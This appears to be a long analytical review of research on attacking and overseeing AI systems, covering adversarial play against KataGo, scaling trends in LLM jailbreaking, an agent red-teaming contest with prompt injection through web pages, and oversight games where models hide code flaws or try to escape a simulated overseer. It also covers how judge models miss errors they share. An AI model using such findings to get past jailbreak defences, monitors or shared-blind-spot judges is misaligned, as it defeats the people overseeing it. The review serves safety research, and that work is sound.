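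Pelrine tried to reproduce several of the new attacks by hand, again after studying the games, and the results varied enormously:

- The gift attack worked against the December 2023 network with no search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.
- That network's own cyclic attack worked at 512 visits, after more than 20 attempts.
- The larger ring, which the adversary had developed against the May 2024 network, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.
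- A cyclic attack on the transformer was the easiest of all, even at 65,536 visits.

Pelrine's general skill was presumably about the same throughout, so a Go rating could not have predicted these differences. Tseng and colleagues think the gift attack is hard for people because it requires a delicate balance, in which KataGo examines the local position enough to choose to make the gift but not enough to detect what follows.

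The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo was then starting to release larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. The win rates therefore describe particular past versions of KataGo, which is still being trained.

### Access, self-play and the spinning top

The adversary played about a million games against a target that couldn't learn from them, and it could query the target's network at will. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one critic calls it misleading to credit humans with beating KataGo when a compute-intensive search found the strategy. The post's author replies that a chess player who prepares with a computer still wins the game.

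Both views have merit, because one concerns finding an attack and the other concerns using it. The access explains how the adversary found a working attack, and someone limited to ordinary games might never have found it. But once the method existed, a person could use it through ordinary play. Pelrine had no access to the inner workings of the KGS bot, which belonged to somebody else and ran a customised version of KataGo.

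A more serious limit is that the flaw may come from self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters a large ring, since neither side has a reason to build one. After the transformer result, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't rule out deep learning in general. A separate team attacked a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, another self-play program, and won 65% of games at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Systems that learn from more varied material could have fewer blind spots of this kind, or different ones, so the win rates here are weak evidence of how easy other AI systems are to break.

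Wang and colleagues also present their loop as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that cycles become rare near the top of a game. The hypothesis could be defended in two ways. First, KataGo is far better than any human but may be far from perfect play, and the hypothesis predicts a single best level only near perfect play. Second, the adversary is a weak player, so the loop is not a cycle among strong players.

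The second defence doesn't fit Nash clustering, the method Czarnecki and colleagues use to find the top. Like the specialist who can beat only the champion, the adversary is part of a loop. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats any professional, and any professional beats the adversary. The adversary, which plays at about 17 kyu, would therefore share the top cluster with KataGo.

The hypothesis may still describe players who are all trying to get better at Go. No player in Czarnecki and colleagues' Go samples had trained for a million games to beat one particular opponent.

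## Does general capability make a language model a better attacker?

The program that beat KataGo played Go at about 17 kyu, so anyone choosing attackers by general strength would have rejected it. General scores are a much better guide when language models attack other language models. The models that do best on a broad academic test tend to be the best attackers, at least on average over many targets.

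### More than 600 pairings

The strongest evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 attacking models against 29 targets. Each attacker tried to jailbreak the targets, meaning to get them to comply with harmful requests they should refuse. The attackers used several automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. A judging model from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, decided which attempts succeeded.

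Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from physics to law, most with ten possible answers. The smallest attackers had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The attackers' scores ranged from 15% to 62%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the weakest attackers did little better than chance.

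The rank correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average attack success was 0.88. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered just over 500 pairs and gave 0.84, which still appears in one passage of the February 2026 revision. The difference hardly matters because, with only 22 attackers, the 95% margin of error around 0.88 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.95. That range should be wider still, because models from the same family are not independent.

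If scores and attack success both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.88 means that if you pick two attackers at random, the one with the higher score will also be the better attacker about 84% of the time. That is a strong result. In one respect it is also better evidence than the records of people playing against machines, because nobody chose which attempts to publish, so failures count as much as successes.

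Attack success was more closely linked to scores on the social-science questions than on the science and engineering ones. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how well their models can persuade and manipulate. That seems reasonable, although a multiple-choice test of psychology or economics measures persuasion only indirectly, and models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others. The finding also slightly weakens the case for a single general score. If some subjects predict attack success better than others, two models with the same average could differ as attackers because they scored well in different subjects.

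### The capability-gap curve

Success depended on the target too, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve that uses only the gap between the two benchmark scores:

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Logit here means log-odds, as in the loop condition for Elo ratings. The gap is the log-odds of the attacker's benchmark score minus the log-odds of the target's, so a model that scores 62% is about one logit ahead of a model that scores 38%.

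When the attacker and target are equally capable, the log-odds of success are −0.79, a success rate of 31%. The rate falls to 7% for an attacker one logit behind the target (log-odds of −1.73 − 0.79 = −2.52) and rises to 72% for an attacker one logit ahead (1.73 − 0.79 = 0.94). Each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6, as a lead of 300 Elo points would. An attacker needs a lead of 0.46 logits to succeed half the time.

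The table applies the curve to three attackers within the range of the study and to three possible targets.

| Attacker's benchmark score | Target scores 38% | Target scores 62% | Target scores 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 38% | 31% | 8% | 1% |
| 62% | 71% | 31% | 5% |

The three attackers are easy to tell apart against the weakest target. Against the strongest, a test with 100 harmful requests would produce about five successes for the best attacker, one for the middle one and probably none for the weakest. The difference between five and one could easily be luck. The curve therefore predicts that attackers will be hardest to compare on the most capable targets, which are often the ones a developer most needs to test.

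Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each target, and the fits were weak for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low success rates may fully explain this, since there is little variation to fit when nearly every attack fails. Success against these models may also depend on something the benchmark doesn't measure. Many more attempts per pairing would help to distinguish these two explanations.

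Four early Llama models from Meta also broke the pattern because they were harder to jailbreak than their benchmark scores predicted. A likely reason is that safety training can make a model refuse more often without increasing its knowledge, so two targets with the same score can differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

The curve is mathematically an Elo rating system whose ratings come from an exam. It has no term for a particular pairing of attacker and target, so it cannot reproduce the earlier example of the generalist and the specialist. If real attackers behave like those two, their results will appear as scatter around the curve.

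### What the averages hide

Averaging over 29 targets removes most of that scatter. In an invented example, attackers' general strength has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each pairing of attacker and target adds its own random effect with the same standard deviation. Against any one target, general strength accounts for half of the variation between attackers. In an average over 29 targets, the standard deviation of the pairing effects shrinks to 15/√29, or about 2.8 points, so general strength accounts for 97% of the variation.

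A benchmark score that correlates at 0.88 with those averages would correlate at only about 0.63 with success against a single target. So the published correlation is compatible with large interactions. It is also compatible with no interactions, in which case the correlation for a single target would be about as high as the one for averages, apart from sampling error. The separate lines for each target are better evidence because they don't average over targets. They support the claim that higher-scoring attackers tend to do better against a given target, with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the doubtful cases.

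The results also count only the best of several attack methods. An attacker that succeeds on 60% of requests with one method and 10% with another gets the same credit as one that succeeds on 60% with both. This makes sense for estimating danger, since a real attacker would keep whichever method worked. But it hides how well an attacker does with each method, which matters for predicting who will do well under particular conditions. With one of the methods alone, the correlation between capability and success was 0.67. Under the bell-curve assumption, this means that the attacker with the higher capability score is the better of two about 73% of the time.

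The method and the number of attempts can make a large difference even when the attacking models stay the same. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) raised average success against eight targets by 13.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 17.5 on another, using the same attacking models but more attempts. On the capability-gap curve, moving from 31% to 48% would require a lead of about 0.4 logits, roughly the difference between benchmark scores of 52% and 62%. If a leaderboard of attackers did not fix the method and the number of attempts, readers could easily mistake effort for ability.

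Errors by the judging model are a smaller concern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human check of one small model's answers, in which 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench judge were harmful. If that figure applied everywhere, true success rates would be about a fifth lower and the order of the attackers would not change. The order could change if some attackers produced more false alarms than others, for example by getting targets to write long answers that look harmful but contain nothing useful.

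Panfilov and colleagues tested only general-purpose language models. Unlike the Go adversary, none of them had trained against one particular target. Among general-purpose models, broad capability may well be the main thing that separates good attackers from bad ones. The experiment therefore helps in choosing which general-purpose model to use as an attacker, but it provides much less evidence about whether a weaker, specially trained model could outperform them all.

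### Choosing among strong candidates

A developer choosing a model to act as an attacker would rule out any that barely beat guessing, and the remaining candidates have similar benchmark scores. A correlation measured over a wide range of scores shrinks over a narrow one, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball very well in the general population but less well among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

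If r is the correlation in the full group and the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The formula follows from splitting the variation in attack success into two parts. With r = 0.88, the benchmark score accounts for r², or 77%, and other causes account for the remaining 23%. When the spread of scores shrinks to 30% of its original size, the score's part shrinks to 0.3² × 0.77, or about 0.07, while the other part stays at 0.23. The score now accounts for 0.07 of the remaining 0.30, or about 24%, and the square root of that share gives a correlation of about 0.49.

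In Panfilov and colleagues' study, 30% of the full range is about 14 percentage points, so a comparable set of candidate models would score between 48% and 62%. The table shows how different starting correlations change.

| | Full range | Spread reduced to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several attack methods | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| One attack method alone | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Single target, in the invented example | 0.63 | 0.24 |

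With a correlation of 0.49, the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better attacker about 66% of the time, compared with 84% in the full group. With a correlation of 0.26, the figure is 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Benchmark scores are similarly limited for picking the best attacker from a larger group. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the candidate with the highest score will on average be only 49% as far above the group's mean attack success as the best attacker. Picking by score is still much better than picking at random, and it may be good enough if testing the candidates is expensive.

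The calculation is only a rough guide. The formula assumes a linear relation, with as much unexplained scatter among strong attackers as among weak ones. It is also meant for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, though the two are usually close at this level. If strong attackers are more predictable than weak ones, the true correlation among them will be higher than 0.49. The uncertainty in the original figure matters more, because starting from 0.72 or 0.95 instead of 0.88 changes the result to about 0.3 or 0.7. Recomputing the correlation for only the best attackers in the study would be a more direct check, but the top third includes only seven of the 22 models.

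General capability does separate billion-parameter models from large ones, and range restriction does not show that the original finding is wrong. But the 0.88 figure does not measure how well the benchmark distinguishes between two large models.

### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues conclude from their curve that human red-teamers may become ineffective as target models improve, because people do not become more capable each year as models do.

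Placing a person on the curve requires assigning them a benchmark score. For a tester assigned 90%, the curve predicts 31% success against a target that also scores 90%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and about 2% against one that scores 98%. These predictions don't depend on how the tester earned the 90% or whether they have ever attacked a model.

But the forecast assumes that general ability predicts attacking ability in people, which needs testing. The curve comes from attacks by language models, whose knowledge, reasoning and skill with words tend to improve together as developers build larger ones. A person is much more likely to be strong in one of these and weak in another. A chemist who does very well on MMLU-Pro might have no idea how to talk a chatbot out of a refusal, which an experienced red-teamer who knows little chemistry might be able to do. The KataGo result also casts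 doubt on the assumption, because Pelrine beat the program despite being much further behind it at Go than an expert is behind today's models on an exam.

The predicted success rates depend heavily on small score differences near the top of the scale. If an attacker and its target both score 38%, raising the attacker's score to 40% raises the predicted success rate from 31% to 34%. If both score 88%, the same two-point gain raises it from 31% to 39%. Log-odds grow quickly as a score approaches 100%, so a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could noticeably change the prediction. Any attacker, human or machine, that scores above 62% is also outside the range Panfilov and colleagues tested.

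The direction of the forecast could still be right. As models get better at recognising harmful requests, many tricks that work today will stop working, and testers will need more attempts for each success. But a low success rate would not make people useless as testers, because developers want to know about weaknesses nobody has found yet. A tester who finds one new weakness in a hundred attempts may be more useful to them than a model that repeats a known attack successfully fifty times.

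### Are more capable targets harder to break?

The capability-gap curve uses a target's benchmark score to predict how well it will resist attack. The four early Llama models were exceptions, and others appeared in a large public competition.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The targets were agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and payment systems. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of misconduct the organisers had chosen.

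The researchers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. They compared each model's average failure rate with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to fail less often, but the exceptions were large enough that the researchers saw little consistent relation. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different failure rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help either. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but had a negligible effect on o3-mini.

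This seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that attack success falls sharply as the target becomes more capable. Range restriction can explain part of the disagreement, because a relation that is strong across small and large models can look weak among large ones alone. The competition included only leading models of its time, while Panfilov and colleagues tested attackers and targets across a much wider range of capability.

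The tasks were different as well. To refuse harmful requests, a chatbot needs to recognise them. An agent may also have to work out whose instructions to follow. In the competition, attacks through third-party material, such as web pages, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation. General knowledge may help less with attacks through third-party material.

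Because o4-mini was not in the competition, none of the stored attacks had been developed against it. In the comparison with o3-mini, it may therefore have looked more robust than it would have if people had spent a month attacking it. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is limited because the two benchmarks use different scales, so nobody knows how much improvement would have been "proportional".

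How robust a model looks also depends on the number of attempts. With a single stored attack per type of misconduct, models failed on 20% to 60% of the types. With ten attacks, most models failed on nearly all of them. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. With a 60% chance, at least one would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, so the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 11. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others, but an attacker who makes many attempts still sees much smaller differences between models than one who makes few.

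A target's capability also affects how much an attacker gains by breaking it. A jailbreak can make a model less competent, so it answers forbidden questions badly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. More capable models lost less ability, and the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it had the most time to think. The tests did not measure how often the jailbreaks work, and most of the jailbreaks do not get past the filters Anthropic now uses. But a capable model that breaks half as often as a weaker one could still be more dangerous if its answers after a jailbreak are much better.

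These irregularities among targets don't necessarily change which attacker a developer should choose. If a model is unusually robust against every attacker, they all do worse but their ranking stays the same. The target's benchmark score would then poorly predict how many attacks succeed, but the attackers' scores could still predict which of them succeeds most often. The ranking would change only if some attackers were unusually good or bad against particular targets.

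The competition data show signs of both patterns. Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on the others too, as one would expect if attacks differed mainly in overall strength. But attacks worked best on the model they had been developed against, and they transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The higher success on the original target is partly built into the data, because an attack was included only if it had already succeeded against that target. The transfer between models from the same developer is harder to explain this way. It suggests that somebody who has spent months breaking one company's models has an advantage with that company's next release, which an MMLU-Pro score would not measure.

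## Does general capability make a language model a better overseer?

An overseer has to recognise failures, which may take different abilities from causing them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having up to 14 language models play four games in which one model tries to stop or expose another. Every model played both roles and got two Elo ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen model. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a general capability score.

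### From a general rating to skill at one game

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to follow a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and more ability brings no further benefit. Along the rising part,

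game rating = E1 + α × (g − g1)

where g is the model's Arena rating, g1 is the Arena rating at which the rise begins, and E1 is the game rating on the lower plateau. The slope α is the number of game points that each extra Arena point is worth. Suppose an overseer wins half its games against a certain opponent. An overseer with 100 more Arena points would win 57% of games against that opponent if the slope were 0.5, 64% if it were 1, and 76% if it were 2.

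Engels and colleagues checked the curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying between one and four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The models' ratings in this game were flat among the weakest models, then rose, then levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the curve well, possibly because Arena votes partly reflect what people like in an answer rather than the model's capability.

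A solved game must have an upper plateau, so this check doesn't show that oversight has one. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified a plateau or only a straight line.

### Four oversight games

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as Arena rating rises | Overseen model's rating as Arena rating rises |
|---|---|---|---|
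| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat |
| Code inspection | Report a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargame | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat |

In Mafia, a higher Arena rating predicts better results in both deception and detection. Detection improves faster than deception, so the overseer's chances against an equally capable opponent should grow as both models improve.

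In debate, a model's general rating predicts how well it judges but not how hard it is to judge when it debates. Engels and colleagues expected no effect for debaters because the same model argues both sides, so any gain in persuasiveness helps the wrong answer as much as the right one. This finding therefore doesn't rule out that more capable models are more persuasive when nobody argues against them.

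Another possible explanation for the judges' improvement is that the more capable ones already knew the answers. The main results come from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions. Better evidence comes from a second set of questions, about texts the judges could not see, on which judges with higher Arena ratings again did better. The pattern was similar on a third set, but on a fourth, BoolQ, judges hardly improved.

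Code inspection is the clearest case where a model's general rating doesn't predict how well it oversees. The rating does predict how well a model does when it is being overseen, but mainly because more capable models more often produced a flaw that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a more capable model had written it.

The scoring may have hidden some differences between inspectors, because an overseer wins automatically when the other model fails to produce a working flaw. Suppose two inspectors catch 40% and 80% of working flaws. If only half the attempts work, they win 70% and 90% of their games, and the gap between them shrinks from about 310 Elo points to about 235. The scoring that Engels and colleagues describe also includes no innocent programs, so an inspector that reported every program would never lose. A high overseer rating in this game could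 reflect suspicion as much as skill. (In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, too, a more capable judge did not raise attackers' eventual success.)

In the wargame, a general rating again predicts success mainly for the overseer. An earlier blog post by the same team, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reported gains in both roles, though the pattern was much less regular for the overseen model. The finding that general capability helps the overseer is therefore more certain than the finding that it does little for the overseen model.

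Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Arena points above the first overseer, if trusted models could check stronger ones in a chain of steps. Their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code inspection and 9.4% for the wargame. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate's rate as the highest of the four. But this comparison is weak evidence for debate, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right in 50% of debates, while random play almost never wins the other games.

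The 400-point gap is also wider than the range of model scores in the experiment, which ran from 1103 to 1377. Arena's leader in November 2026 had 1526 points, so today's best models are probably well above that range, even if Arena's scale has shifted. Eleven of the 14 models came from Google or Meta, which makes the sample less varied than it looks. The models also acted out roles from a prompt, and a model that described a plan well in a game might not be able to carry it out.

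### Two overseers with the same accuracy

Giving each model separate ratings for oversight and evasion still leaves out interactions between particular models. For example, an overseer may be unusually bad at checking one model because the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose a target answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. Overseers A and B each answer the same questions, also get 800 right, and flag every answer they disagree with. A makes most of the same mistakes as the target, and B makes few of them.

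| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Target's 200 errors that the overseer shares | 160 | 40 |
| Target's errors caught | 40 | 160 |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Accuracy of the answers that pass | 82.6% | 94.1% |

B catches four times as many errors as A, although any benchmark average over these questions would score them the same. B also raises four times as many false alarms, so someone has to check 320 flagged answers instead of 80. The extra work is worthwhile if errors do serious harm and flagged answers are easy to check.

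A less accurate overseer can catch more errors than A. If a third overseer were right only 70% of the time but its errors were independent of the target's, it would share 60 of the target's errors and catch the other 140. It would also wrongly flag 240 correct answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

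similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time would, by chance, both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. Model A agrees with the target on 92% of questions, which gives a similarity of 0.24/0.32, or 0.75. Model B agrees on 68%, which gives zero. A negative value would mean two models agree less often than expected by chance.

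When a question has more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This makes sense for oversight, because an overseer with a different wrong answer would still object to the target's answer. CAPA also uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

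To test whether similarity affects judgements, Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to MMLU-Pro questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation is harmless, because accurate models resemble a good judge and also deserve high marks. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

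One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

This kind of favouritism could have affected the wargame, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash both played and decided who won. Three of the four highest-rated models in that experiment were Gemini models. But strong favouritism should also have raised Gemini models' ratings in the overseen role, and ratings in that role hardly rose.

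Dissimilar supervisors are also more useful in training. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples and then trained larger models on those labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 percentage points, although their supervisors were only 4.1 points above that starting accuracy. Gains were greatest where supervisor and student made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of that correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, and controlling for it reduced the correlation to −0.35.

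The larger models would have gained 11.2 points from training on correct labels. Goel and colleagues estimate that the models could have gained 14.1 points if they had also learned everything that only their supervisors knew.

All these results are correlations, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability. They also rely on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, so they may not hold for long answers or agents' behavior.

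The most direct test of whether good problem-solvers make good checkers is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate at marking answers, but problem-solving ability was a much weaker predictor of how much a checker improved the final answers.

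Lu and colleagues measure that improvement as the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example above, the improvement is 2.6 points for A and 14.1 for B. It was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked a model from another family. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. Even among checkers from other families, the improvement was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

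More capable models also tend to share more mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options.

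Much newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a standard test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of leading models.

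These figures allow a rough comparison of two ways to check a leading judge that is right 92% of the time. Another leading judge would catch about 40% of its errors and wrongly object to 3–4% of its correct decisions. A typical small judge would catch about 55% of its errors but wrongly object to a third of its correct decisions. Most of the small judge's objections would therefore be wrong, so the more capable judge would be the better choice for someone who has time to check only a few objections. The right choice depends on how much trouble false alarms cause and on which judge is being checked, and a general rating doesn't account for either.

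### Human judges in debates

People are often far less capable than the models they oversee, at least on the questions in dispute. Researchers hope debate can make up for this by having one model point out errors in another's argument. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people who had no special knowledge of the topics. About half began with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Judges in the main debate condition improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those in consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

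However, the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so its judges would also have improved if they had abandoned their beliefs and guessed. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the final difference of nine points is a little more than one standard error. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy.

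*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Model judges did about as well as people, at 69.8%, but reached 78.5% when the researchers gave them human-like personas. A persona is only an added instruction, so a model's leaderboard rating would not reflect this improvement.

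Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges. Their accuracy before and after reading a debate, without any instructed beliefs, was as follows.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Initial accuracy separates the smallest model from the rest, but it poorly predicts how the others finish. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy and finished 11 points apart. Every model except Gemma-3-4B made far fewer mistakes than people did, but the researchers had deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs.

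### Experts, lay people and confidence

Subject knowledge should help a human overseer most when the model lacks it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, the participants probably did well by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

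Recchia and colleagues gave 192 lay people difficult questions and a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern. Teams of people and AI systems tended to do better than either member alone when the person was better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI system alone when the system was better.

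Experts can also trust a system too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of the oesophagus for signs of disease with advice from an AI system. When the advice was correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and less likely to correct a mistake. This result covers only good advice, and an expert's scepticism might be valuable when the advice is bad.

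*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice bad advice by planting errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They afterwards changed their own ratings for only 21% of the assessments with planted errors and 17% of the correct ones. Many evidently noticed a problem without changing their ratings, so a test that counts only changed ratings would underestimate what experts notice.

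Overseers' confidence may help a developer pick out the better judgements within one kind of task, but it may not show which tasks people oversee badly. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61.3% of all judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that 36 people overseeing coding agents were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect.

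## Who succeeds among human red-teamers

When the attackers in an experiment are language models, researchers have a capability score for each one. Contests for human red-teamers rarely provide such scores. They record thousands of attempts and which ones worked, but usually very little about the people who made them.

### A contest that most active players nearly finished

In September 2025 the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day capture-the-flag contest called ai_gon3_rogu3. In this kind of contest, players prove that they have broken a system by submitting a secret text, the flag. Each of the 11 challenges was an AI application that players had to trick into revealing protected data or making a wrong decision. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*.

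Of the 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11. Bozdemir and colleagues describe a split between a third who solved everything and many who solved very little. That description fits the registrants better than the 217 active players, who solved a median of ten challenges. Even the 93 active players who solved fewer than ten averaged about five. Many of the 287 people who solved nothing probably never started, because the logs contain only 344 launches that did not lead to a solution, and at least 96 of those came from players who had solved another challenge.

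The last challenge was much harder than the rest, and only 74 players solved it. Bozdemir and colleagues compare players' results on it by "experience tier", but the tier is the number of challenges a player solved in the same contest, including the last one. Readers can use their figures to recount the tiers without the last challenge.

| Result on the other ten challenges | Players | Tried the last challenge | Solved it |
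|---|---|---|---|
| Solved all ten | 123 | 123 | 72 (59% of those who tried) |
| Solved fewer than ten | 94 | 47 | 2 (4% of those who tried) |

Success at attacking AI systems therefore strongly predicted success at a harder attack of the same general kind. Persistence must explain some of this, since a player who has worked through ten challenges clearly has the time and motivation for another. The contest can't show whether a general rating would also have predicted this, because the logs don't record what players had studied or done before.

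Differences in players' availability can also look like differences in skill. In the logs, 68 players solved their first challenge more than a day after the contest opened. Most of them had started late, though Bozdemir and colleagues suggest at one point that the delay reflects a divide between practitioners and newcomers. When time is counted from each player's first launch of a challenge, only 11 took more than a day, and 158 took less than an hour.

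### Past contests, knowledge and practice with AI

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) did ask players about their backgrounds. They recruited 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. The 17 challenges were security puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web applications, and players could use an AI assistant. The results therefore concern using AI to break other systems, which may take different skills from breaking the AI itself.

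Participants reported how many such contests they had attended, how well they knew the subject areas, and how many security challenges they had solved with the help of AI.

The number of contests participants had previously attended did little to predict who would do well. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer, and four of them were attending their first. But most of the participants were inexperienced. Seventeen of the 41 had never attended a contest, so ten people chosen at random would also include about four first-timers. The top ten's inexperience is therefore not evidence that experience is useless or harmful. With only ten people, the result is also compatible with a moderate relation in either direction.

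Knowledge of the subject was a much better predictor. Seven of those eight high scorers rated their own knowledge as at least intermediate, compared with 19 of all 41 participants. Eight people drawn at random from the 41 would include seven or more with that level of knowledge only about 1% of the time. In one high-scoring team of three, the member who reported the most knowledge earned 60% of the points, despite attending only one earlier contest.

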